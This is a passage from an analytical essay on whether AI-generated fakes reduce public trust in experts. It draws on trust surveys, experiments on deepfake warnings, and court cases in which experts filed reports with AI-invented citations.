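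*It's All Fake News!* (Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in an experiment with 637 Americans. Information about false reports in traditional and social media made participants less willing to get news from traditional outlets, social media or AI. Prior trust in the media made no significant difference. Dobber and colleagues had also expected alarming articles about generative AI to send people to journalism, but found lower trust in journalism.

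The model could reconcile some of these results. Thorson's headlines placed the problem on social media, so readers could see newspapers as protected from it, with a low α. Rasul and colleagues gave some participants information about falsehoods in traditional news, which is closer to a uniform shock. If this is right, the same growth in fakes could help or hurt a good source, depending on where the public thinks the fakes end up. But the studies differ in many other ways, and only the one at Süddeutsche Zeitung measured what people did over the following months.

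A source that keeps fakes out also has to convince readers that it does. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults an article from The Conversation, an outlet led by academics, with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. The choice of image made little difference to demand for the outlet's newsletter, which between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group asked for. But many readers doubted even the real photograph. Without a credit, 47% of those who saw it thought it was AI-made, and adding the agency's credit only reduced this to 43%. People who took the image for AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. That gap may overstate the harm done by suspicion, since people who already disliked the outlet could have been quicker to suspect it.

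### Scientists, officials and people who trust nobody

Campante and colleagues suggest at the end of their slides that the findings have implications for experts in the age of AI, but they offer no data on experts. The argument applies best to institutions that people can reach directly. A parent who no longer believes the vaccine advice in a social media feed can go to the website of a hospital or a health ministry. If the site has kept its standards, the parent has more reason to use it than before, even while trusting it slightly less.

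This view applies less well to an individual scientist. Most people learn of a toxicologist's report only from a news story, a post or a chatbot's answer, and the noise in that channel affects them however careful the toxicologist was. Science also can't count on a low α. Zhao and colleagues followed invented references from preprints into journals, and most remained in the published versions.

A food safety agency also differs from a newspaper in how it is funded. A newspaper that keeps fakes out can win subscribers and spend their fees on more checking. More visits to an agency's website bring in no revenue to pay for the extra work, so the public could come to need the agency more while its budget stays the same or shrinks. Governments could decide to increase the budget, but that would be a political choice, and nothing in the model leads to it.

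The argument is weakest for people who already trusted no established source. If someone thinks newspapers, scientists and anonymous accounts are equally unreliable, more fakes affect every source equally, and none gains. But many people who distrust the mainstream do trust someone. Rasul and colleagues cite a study of 11 countries in which the more people distrusted the news media, the more likely they were to use non-traditional outlets as their main source.

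Such people may respond to fakes as the model predicts, by relying more on whichever source they believe has the fewest fakes. This is a sensible defence for a reader who has picked a good newspaper, but a reader who has picked a supplement seller with a popular podcast would listen to the seller more as fakes spread.

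## The view that trust in experts has hardly moved

Campante and colleagues accept that fakes lower trust in genuine sources, at least a little. Other researchers doubt that AI has lowered this trust on any large scale, arguing that most people rarely see misinformation and that societies have coped with convincing fakes before. There is some support for their view in surveys, which found that Americans had as much confidence in scientists in October 2025 as they did shortly before ChatGPT's release.

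### Why more fakes may not mean more believers

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) respond to early predictions that generative AI would flood the public with falsehoods. They argue that demand limits how much misinformation people read, because the supply was already far larger than anyone could use. The average internet user reads very little misinformation. A small, very active group reads most of it, and these people tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. They could easily find accurate reporting but reject it, so many more false articles would hardly change what they read.

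AI might also make false articles look more professional or scientific, and Simon, Altay and Mercier grant that this can sway readers. But AI helps reliable writers too, and people read far more reliable content than misleading content. If someone reads 50 reliable articles for every misleading one, making each reliable article 1% more convincing would offset making the misleading one 50% more convincing. The researchers estimate that AI would have to help misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it helps reliable content for the harm to outweigh the benefit.

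They also doubted that AI would make propaganda much more persuasive. Simon and Altay returned to this question in 2025 in *Don't Panic Yet*, which concludes that AI mattered much less in the 2024 elections than politicians' own willingness to lie. Changing minds is hard by any method. In one experiment they cite, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

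The doubts about persuasion look weaker now. In three experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that language models can effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026). Propagandists, unlike experimenters, must first get people's attention. Chatbots may make that easier, since many people now go to them for information. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, weekly use of AI systems almost doubled in a year, from 18% to 34%.

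These arguments are mostly about whether people will believe false things, but spillover distrust means doubting true ones, which people can do without ever reading a fake. People who stick to mainstream sources also encounter AI text, which Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers.

Simon and Altay cite evidence that excessive doubt is a common mistake. In a meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, people were good at telling true news from false, but they leaned towards answering "false" and so were too sceptical of true stories. Simon and Altay present this as a reason why persuasion is hard, but it is also a problem for an honest expert who wants people to believe a surprising result. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier warned that exaggerated alarm about AI could lower trust in accurate news. They also noted that most of their evidence came from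 wealthy democracies with competitive media.

### How earlier societies lived with fakes

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues on philosophical grounds against the prediction that deepfakes will destroy people's ability to learn from recordings. Rini had argued that recordings can keep human testimony honest because viewers don't need to trust anyone to learn from them. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always relied on other people, though rarely on one person in particular. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on whoever designed, made and maintained it, which the philosopher Sandy Goldberg calls diffuse epistemic dependence. Someone who believes a news photograph likewise relies on photographers and editors to follow their profession's norms and to punish colleagues who don't. On this view, deepfakes breach norms that people have always occasionally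 broken, so they make recordings less reliable without turning them into a different kind of evidence.

Faked photographs are almost as old as photography. William Mumler passed off multiple exposures as photographs of spirits, and after his trial in 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. In 1871, Eugène Appert fabricated pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune by pasting the heads of real Communards onto pictures of actors. Newspapers of the 1880s routinely altered the photographs they printed.

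Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher to explain how the press moved away from faking. Reporters in the 1880s commonly invented details to add colour, and "fake" was a neutral word for the technique. By the late 1890s, journalists had built a professional identity around reporting facts, and "fake" had become an insult. Press photographers later made the same change, and neither group needed a machine to detect fakes.

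Experts could respond to AI text in a similar way, if journals, universities and licensing bodies punished people who put their names to text they hadn't checked. But someone has to enforce such norms, and the journals that Zhao and colleagues checked let most invented references through. Professional norms also do little to restrain outsiders. A licensing body can't punish an invented doctor the way a newspaper can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture.

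### Trust before and after ChatGPT

Since 2016, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults how much confidence they have in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". The table gives the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Each percentage is the sum of two rounded figures, so some may differ by a point from Pew's published totals.

| Group | Apr 2020 | Dec 2021 | Sept 2022 | Sept 2023 | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 |
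|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 87 | 78 | 77 | 73 | 77 | 77 |
| Medical scientists | 89 | 78 | 80 | 78 | 78 | 79 |
| Journalists | 48 | 40 | 44 | 42 | 45 | 47 |
| Police officers | 78 | 69 | 70 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| The military | 83 | 74 | 77 | 74 | 78 | 76 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the third and fourth of these surveys, and confidence in scientists then fell by four points. The timing is weak evidence that AI text caused the fall, because confidence in the military fell by three points in the same year and confidence in business leaders by four, and AI text can hardly explain those declines. Confidence in scientists had also regained the four points by 2024, even though AI text kept spreading.

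If AI text were eroding trust, trust in scientists and journalists should have fallen relative to trust in police officers and the military, whom the public doesn't judge mainly by what they write. But trust in scientists and police officers was the same in October 2025 as in September 2022, while trust in journalists rose three points and trust in the military fell one. The comparison is crude, since each group has its own scandals and political allies, but it shows no sign of damage from AI.

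The surveys could still miss a small effect. Pew asked only half of its 2025 sample, 2,565 people, about scientists. The margin of error for the full sample is 1.7 points, which implies about 2.4 for the half and about 3.4 for the difference between two such halves. AI text could therefore have lowered trust in scientists by two or three points without the surveys detecting it.

Trust in American doctors has moved more than this view suggests, whatever the cause. Pew's "medical scientists" are researchers, and people may feel differently about the doctors who treat them. In Gallup's yearly American poll on the honesty of different professions, doctors' ratings fell between 2020 and 2024, a decline that began before ChatGPT's release and continued after it. Ipsos, a polling company, found in 2024 that people in 32 countries considered doctors the most trustworthy of the professions it listed,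 with scientists second, but a single ranking can't show whether trust has changed.

The Ipsos ranking appears in *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026), a Nature feature that gathers surveys from many countries. In the largest, which covered nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023, scientists' average trust score was 3.6 out of 5. In a 2025 survey of 28 countries by the Edelman Trust Institute, 76% of respondents trusted scientists and 54% trusted journalists. These figures show that trust in scientists starts from a high level, though it may not extend to those who work on AI.

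Pearson also reports a much steeper fall in Britain, where the share of people who trust science "a lot" dropped from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026, although 84% still had at least some trust. Both the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT happened in this period, so the two figures alone can't show which mattered.

The share of Americans with strong confidence in scientists seems to have fallen before AI text became common. In the General Social Survey, the share with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community fell sharply in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only in the last month of the year. In Pew's surveys, the share with a great deal of confidence in scientists fell from 39% in April 2020 to 29% in December 2021, and was 28% in October 2025.

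### The pandemic and party politics

Most of the American decline happened among Republicans during the pandemic. According to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, 85% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020. That share had fallen 22 points by December 2021, to about 63%, and was 65% in October 2025. Over the whole period, the share barely changed among Democrats, going from 91% to 90%.

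The split between the parties is older than the pandemic. Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* that overall trust had been high and stable for half a century, but that Republicans began that period trusting scientists more than Democrats did and now trust them less. Religious people and people without a college degree have trusted scientists less throughout, and many of them have since moved to the Republican party.

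Such moves can create a gap without anyone changing their mind about science. Suppose each party has 100 supporters, 80 of whom trust scientists. If ten distrustful Democrats and ten trusting Republicans swap parties, 90 Democrats and 70 Republicans will trust scientists. That is a 20-point gap, but the national total is still 160 out of 200.

However, party switching can't explain a fall of 22 points in 20 months. Researchers Pearson interviewed blame the fight over vaccines, masks and lockdowns, and the politicians who used it. The journal *Public Understanding of Science* published a similar account in July 2026. *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) describes the recent trends as part of a long drift apart between the two sides, with no general loss of confidence.

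Politics fits the pattern better than AI text does. AI text reaches supporters of every party, so there is no obvious reason it would turn only Republicans against scientists, and most of that shift came before ChatGPT was released. The link between politics and trust also varies by country. In the survey of 68 countries, people on the right trusted scientists less in countries including Canada, Brazil, Italy and Britain. In other countries, they trusted scientists more or there was no link.

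People can also believe that trust has collapsed when it hasn't. Schulman and colleagues found that Democrats think the gap between the parties in trust in scientists is more than twice its real size, because they greatly underestimate how much Republicans trust scientists. Something similar may happen with AI. Simon and Altay point to the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that the media influences others more easily than it influences them.

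### What a steady average can hide

Confidence in scientists rose by four points between 2023 and 2025. It might have risen by seven without AI text, as memories of lockdown faded. The trend reflects the combined effect of everything that happened, so it can neither establish nor rule out a harm from AI text that some other change offset. But those who predicted a collapse in trust have to explain what could have offset such a large effect.

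The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. A reader who comes to believe that half of all messages come from fabricated experts will trust any single message less, but might think as highly of real experts as before. That reader could give Pew the same answers about scientists. The 68-country survey would have the same problem, because its questions were about scientists' competence, integrity, openness and benevolence, and a reader can believe scientists have all four while doubting that a scientist wrote a particular article.

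Two of the British surveys that Pearson cites suggest that this gap exists. In one, 84% of respondents had at least some trust in science, but in the other only 40% thought that the science information they hear is "generally true". The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, and people had reasons to doubt what they heard about science long before AI. But distrust caused by AI text would show up first in answers to questions about the information people hear.

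Experts can also lose influence while keeping the public's trust. David Bersoff, the head of research at the Edelman Trust Institute, told Pearson that scientists are "not losing the trust battle. They're losing the influence battle". He blames this on better-equipped rivals and on scientists' own insistence on facts and data. In one of the British surveys, 38% felt that there is now so much information about science that nobody can tell what is true. If AI text adds to that volume, a scientist's warning could go unread even though most people would have believed it.

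### Asking people about AI directly

Many people say they worry about AI in surveys that mention it. *Don't Panic Yet* cites one in which 84% of people across eight countries were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. The Reuters Institute found that people expect news to become cheaper but less trustworthy if AI plays a larger role in it. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey comparing the public's views of AI with those of people who work on it, respondents rated AI's effect on the reliability of information more negatively than any other effect on society. But all these people were judging AI and what it produces, and they could worry a great deal about fake articles while still trusting their own doctor or newspaper.

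In August 2026, Use.AI, a company that sells access to several AI models through a single interface, announced an "expertise recession" after surveying 15,428 people about their trust in professionals. TechSpot's *AI is driving an "expertise recession" as people increasingly question professional credentials* (2026) reports that 53% use AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether they agree with it, and that 46% said credentials carry less weight than they used to because AI users can now investigate claims for themselves. Among adults under 35, 70% said AI had made them more willing to question professionals, compared with 49% of people aged 45 or older.

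These answers describe almost the opposite of spillover distrust. Patients who check a doctor's explanation with a chatbot trust AI text enough to judge the doctor by it, and they would have less reason to do this if they had become wary of AI text. If the survey shows a threat to doctors, it is competition from a source that patients find useful.

Checking a professional's advice doesn't necessarily mean distrusting it. A patient may find that the chatbot agrees and become more confident in the doctor, and the published figures don't show how often this happened. The headline of TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* claims more than the article's figures support. The 64% it reports were "more confident challenging advice", which describes confidence in themselves. The question about credentials also combines two claims, that credentials count for less and that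 AI is the reason, so a person who accepts only the first has no good answer.

Use.AI has an interest in the result, since it sells the tool that respondents say they use for checking. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* notes that the press release for another of the company's surveys gave neither the sampling method nor the margin of error. The August survey also relied on respondents' memories of how they felt about professionals before AI, and people remember their past feelings poorly.

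An earlier Use.AI poll, from June 2026, included a more relevant question. In Cooperative Agency's *How AI is fueling the expert without expertise economy*, a press release for the company, 44% of respondents said that AI makes it harder to tell who is actually qualified, while 62% said it makes complex topics easier to understand. If the 44% are right, people have become worse at telling real experts from false ones. But they could be trusting impostors or doubting real experts, and only doubting real experts would count as distrust.

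To isolate the effect of AI text, researchers would have to ask about particular pieces of advice. They could show people a page of medical advice under a doctor's name, then ask how likely it is that the doctor wrote it and how far they would rely on it. They could also ask how far the same people would rely on this advice if the doctor gave it in person. Politics and the pandemic should affect both answers about reliance, whereas AI text should mainly affect the one about the written page. If researchers repeated the questions each year, a first estimate would be

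effect of AI text ≈ change in reliance on written advice − change in reliance on spoken advice.

If reliance on the page fell from 70% to 62% while reliance on the doctor in person fell from 80% to 77%, the estimated loss would be five points. Something else, such as anger at social media companies, might have reduced reliance on online writing in the same years. The researchers could test for this by reminding a random half of the respondents about AI text before they answer, and checking whether the gap between page and doctor is wider in that half. But a survey that began now would have no answers from before November 2022, so it could only measure changes since it started.

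## The view that some of the distrust is deserved

On this view, readers are right to trust careless experts less, and the experts are the ones who need to change. If scientists had become less reliable, steady public confidence in them would be a problem. Similarly, a patient is safer if they notice that their doctor has started passing on a chatbot's answers without reading them.

### Trust that matches reliability

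In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the common ideas that trust has greatly declined, that people should trust more, and that society's task is to rebuild trust. As an example of people who trusted too much, she cites those who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff (VoiceTube transcript). She thinks the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". To place trust well, people have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

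O'Neill also doubts that people distrust experts as much as they say, and the supposed crisis of trust may lie mostly in what they tell pollsters. In *Onora O'Neill*, a Times Higher Education interview, she points out that people who claim not to trust hospital consultants still want their operations and get cross when these are delayed.

Her argument implies that experts, as well as readers, have obligations. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, she argues that systems of accountability should support trustworthiness, and so help people decide when to give or refuse trust. Novices need this help because they can rarely judge an expert's work directly, as Goldman showed, though they can at least look up its references.

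### Experts who passed on unchecked AI text

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, wrote a declaration for Minnesota's attorney general, who was defending a state law restricting election deepfakes. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third, according to the Minnesota federal district court's January 2025 order in *Kohls v. Ellison*. Hancock had drafted it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to GovTech, he explained that the word "cite" was a placeholder in his draft, and that the model apparently treated it as an instruction and made up sources.

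The people challenging the law reported the fabrication to the court. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to consider the declaration and would not let the attorney general file a corrected one. She accepted that Hancock was qualified and had made an innocent mistake, and she did not fault him for using AI. But he had signed the document under penalty of perjury without checking its references, although he usually used software to check those in his academic articles. In O'Neill's terms, he was competent and honest but, on this occasion, unreliable. The judge admitted a declaration on much the same subjects by another misinformation researcher, Jevin West, so her distrust did not extend to the whole field.

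Later in 2025, a court was more lenient about an expert declaration submitted by the AI company Anthropic, which music publishers were suing over copyright. The publishers' lawyers pointed out that one of the declaration's citations was wrong. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) explains that the citation was fictitious but linked to a real article. The court struck out only the paragraph that relied on the citation, but said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

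Another judge let an expert testify even though the expert had cited non-existent sources. In a ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, the judge found that the expert's opinions otherwise rested on reliable scientific methods. The judge suggested that the other side could question the expert about the false sources at trial and perhaps recover its costs.

Governments have received such work too. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients, for a fee of about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it cited non-existent works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. One reference credited a law professor at his university with a book Rudge had never heard of. Few laypeople would have known the professor's work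 well enough to be suspicious. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

The most damaging mistake of this kind in 2026 came in *LeDoux v. Outliers*, in which a nurse claimed that the Army had court-martialled her after she took tainted supplements. According to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al*, opposing lawyers alleged in February that her lawyer's filings contained dozens of AI fabrications, and the lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI. The lawyer later conceded that two AI tools had generated the false citations and that she had helped to prepare the expert reports. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) adds that the experts apparently didn't check the citations.

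In August the court excluded one expert's report under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which admits expert testimony only if it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Without that report the nurse had too little evidence, and the court dismissed her case for good. She lost far more than the people who had made the mistakes. Her lawyer's sanction was $3,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026).

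An explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. In the Texas lawsuit that followed, the industrial company 3M hired an expert to defend its conduct. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) recounts that lawyers for the victims obtained 350 pages of his ChatGPT chats during a deposition. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* takes its title from one of his instructions to the chatbot. He also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

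The victims' lawyers said that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. 3M tried to have the expert disqualified, but the victims' lawyers called him to the stand to explain himself. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million, and 3M plans to appeal. The verdict can't show how much the report mattered, since the jurors had other evidence too. A reader who checked only whether the report's references existed could have missed the main reasons for distrust, which were visible in the expert's chats. He had asked for a conclusion in advance and seemed not to recognise equipment that mattered to the case.

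### The count of court cases, and proposed Rule 707

The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps the most widely used count of court cases involving "hallucinations", the usual term for material that an AI model invents. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and it leaves out fakes that no court discussed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

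The numbers may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, but part of the fall may reflect delays in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. The current total minus this year's cases is 944, so Charlotin has apparently found more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

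Very few of these cases are listed under expert witnesses. The legal data company Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found 885 listed under people representing themselves and 587 under lawyers. The other 20 or so included judges and prosecutors as well as experts, so experts make up at most 1.3% of the American total by these labels. The true share may be higher, because cases like *LeDoux*, where a lawyer used AI to help prepare an expert's report, could be listed under the lawyer. The Texas Lawbook also warns that lawyers may find it harder to detect AI misuse by their experts than to police their own.

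Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would not have applied to Hancock or to 3M's expert, because it covers only machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. For example, if a party offered a program's estimate of a car's speed without calling an engineer to defend it, the estimate would have to pass the reliability test that Rule 702 sets for human experts. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule would stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by not calling an expert. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

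Judges can already demand more information from experts who use AI. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a US district judge's ruling about an expert whose team had used AI to choose which documents she would review. The federal rules of civil procedure require experts to disclose the basis for their opinions, and the judge held that this included the team's prompts. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. If other judges follow this ruling, opponents will be able to look for instructions like those of 3M's expert without relying on luck at a deposition.

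### Experts and journalists who do not exist

Some experts quoted in the press are invented. A June 2026 Techdirt post tagged *hallucinations* lists five people whom a site called News-USA Today quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. None of them exists. The group could spot the fakes because it knows its own staff, and a suspicious reader could have checked its website for the names.

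Better-known publications have been fooled as well. In August 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette reported that at least six outlets, including Wired and Business Insider, had removed apparently AI-written articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard. Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, had become suspicious when Blanchard offered him a story about a Colorado town he could find no trace of. Editors at the other outlets had published stories under the name without establishing who was behind it.

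Government propagandists use invented people deliberately. The Record reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, and its local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

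Readers are right to trust these outlets less, since checking that a contributor exists is part of an editor's job. But a reader who finds a fake lawyer on News-USA Today has learned almost nothing about real digital rights lawyers. Trusting them less as a result would be spillover distrust, which O'Neill's argument doesn't support.

### How much distrust the errors justify

The known cases are few compared with the amount of expert testimony. Charlotin himself told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to lawyers, compared an earlier American count of about 955 with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or about one known case for every 41,000 filed.

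Clio concedes that this includes only the fakes that someone caught. In *Kohls*, *LeDoux* and the 3M case, the opposing side had lawyers whose job was to look for weaknesses. A doctor's leaflet or a consultant's report has no such opponent. Deloitte's errors came to light because one specialist happened to read the report closely. Even at a large preprint archive where moderators screen papers, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of invented references in submissions got through.

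Automatic checks can make the problem look larger than it is. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI models to find them. GPT-5, no longer a leading model, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55%. Together these figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of survey papers about AI were fabricated. After a second audit using the papers' source files, the figure fell to about 0.14%.

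So the true rate is uncertain, but the mixing calculation for fabricated experts can also show how high it would have to be to justify a given discount. Suppose that careful experts are again right 95% of the time, but that experts who pass on unchecked AI text are right 70% of the time. If a share s of reports is careless, then

confidence = 0.95 − 0.25s.

Each additional percentage point of discount is therefore justified only if another 4% of reports are careless. A patient who acts on advice only when they are at least 80% sure it is right should keep following experts unless more than 60% of their reports are careless.

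Checking the references changes the answer a great deal. Suppose also that half of careless reports contain an invented reference, while only one careful report in 1,000 contains one that looks invented, perhaps because of a garbled title. Bayes' rule then gives the following levels of confidence:

| Share of reports that are careless | Before checking | If every reference exists | If one looks invented |
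|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 74% |
| 5% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 71% |
| 20% | 90% | 92.2% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% | 84.3% | 70% |

When few reports are careless, the reader should trust experts in general only slightly less, but should trust an expert who has cited an invented source much less. Provinzino treated West roughly the first way and Hancock the second.

The court figures would justify almost no general discount. Only one case in 41,000 is known to be affected, so for the true rate to be 4%, courts would have to be catching only about one affected case in 1,640. But most court cases involve no expert report, so these figures are weak evidence about experts.

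The figures for scientific papers are less comforting. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. If those papers make up half of the careless ones, as the table assumes, then 4% to 46% of papers are careless, and the fair discount is between 1 and 11.5 points. The upper figure is probably too high, because one bad reference in a long list may have nothing to do with a paper's findings. Hancock, for example, stood by every claim in his declaration, including those with invented sources. But references are among the easiest things to check, so an author who didn't check them may have left worse errors elsewhere.

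Courts sometimes discount an expert's evidence more than this arithmetic justifies. Excluding a report that is right 70% of the time discards useful evidence. Provinzino had other reasons for exclusion, including that fake sources waste the opposing side's time and money and that signing under penalty of perjury is a serious act. Exclusion also gives the next expert a strong reason to check their sources. But a judge who only wanted to match trust to reliability would more often let the expert testify and tell the jury about the invented sources.

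## Do warnings about AI make people doubt true reports?

Spillover distrust would harm even experts who did nothing wrong, whereas a judge who discounts an expert for citing invented sources is responding to something that expert did. Surveys can't isolate spillover distrust, but experiments can, by warning a random group of people about fakes, leaving another group unwarned, and comparing how much each group trusts genuine material. In most of these experiments, the warned group trusted genuine material a little less immediately afterwards. Nearly all of the experiments concern news, though, and many used pictures or video.

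### Deepfake warnings and coverage of misinformation

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, describe two online experiments with Americans in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. A random half of each group also saw a message above the clip warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Participants then rated their agreement that the video was fake on a seven-point scale. The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video. These increases did not differ significantly, so the warning made viewers more suspicious without helping them tell the deepfake from the real video.

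The second experiment used real footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that he was a Republican, so the promise was likely to surprise them. The same warning increased the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. When asked whether Romney had ever supported access to abortion, warned participants were also 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that he had. Readers could miss an expert's surprising but true finding in the same way.

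However, the warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers could reasonably have taken it as a hint about that clip. Reading a news story about deepfakes a week earlier would probably have less effect.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested messages that people see more often, though none was about AI. Between August and October 2022, 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. Some first saw mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation. Among Americans, the usual kind of news coverage lowered the ratings of false claims by 0.14 points and of true claims by 0.13 points. In Poland it also lowered the ratings of true claims by 0.13 points, and participants became worse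 at telling true claims from false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were not significant.

Coverage that added that misinformation is rare lowered the ratings of true claims by about as much, although the researchers had hoped the addition would prevent this. The test may not have been fair, because the versions differed only slightly and more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed what their version emphasised.

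When the team surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. Although participants had doubted some true claims, most of the messages had no effect on their trust in institutions or professions, including scientists.

### Two experiments on generative AI

In June 2023, Dobber and colleagues gave 658 Dutch adults one short news article each. Five groups each read a different version of an article about generative AI: neutral, hopeful, reassuring, alarmist or focused on what society could lose. A control group read about older workers. On a seven-point scale, trust in journalism was 0.44 points lower in the alarmist group than in the control group, and 0.35 points lower in the group that read about losses. The researchers had predicted that the alarmist and loss-focused articles would raise trust, because worried readers would value journalists' fact-checking.

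Participants who read the articles were about as certain as the control group when judging whether four captioned news pictures were genuine, although the researchers had also expected the articles to make people less certain about what is real. Their plans to follow or pay for the news didn't change either, which is odd if, as the researchers suggest, people reacted by rejecting all information to avoid being fooled.

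With only about 110 people in each group, a fall in trust had to exceed roughly 0.32 points to be significant. If the true fall were half that size, the experiment would usually have missed it, and any significant fall it found would have been at least twice the true one. It is also unclear how much the alarming tone mattered. The hopeful and reassuring articles mentioned that AI can fabricate convincing images, yet neither significantly lowered trust, which suggests that tone mattered. But a direct comparison found no significant difference in trust between readers of the alarmist article and readers of the neutral article about AI.

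*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a video about AI would make people doubt specific news items. In November 2023, the researchers divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One watched a two-minute video that showed how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a false news report about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched a video about using the same tools to create a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The control group watched no video. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four real and four AI-made, and said whether they thought each event had happened.

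Most people who had watched the disinformation video said it scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe". Viewers were also more likely than the control group to answer that an event had not happened, with an odds ratio of 1.16. If the control group gave this answer 52% of the time, viewers would give it about 56% of the time. Each person judged eight items, so that would be roughly one extra such answer for every three people. The researchers found no sign that the increase was limited to false items.

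The group that watched the art video fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment therefore can't show whether people responded to the warning about disinformation or to seeing what AI can do. In either case, people would be doubting genuine news because they had learned more about AI, which is spillover distrust.

### Discrimination and response bias

Someone who answers "fake" more often may have become better at spotting fakes, or may just be more suspicious of everything. The two measures introduced earlier, discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), separate these possibilities. Let H be the share of false items that a person calls fake, and F the share of true items that the person calls fake. Then

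d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

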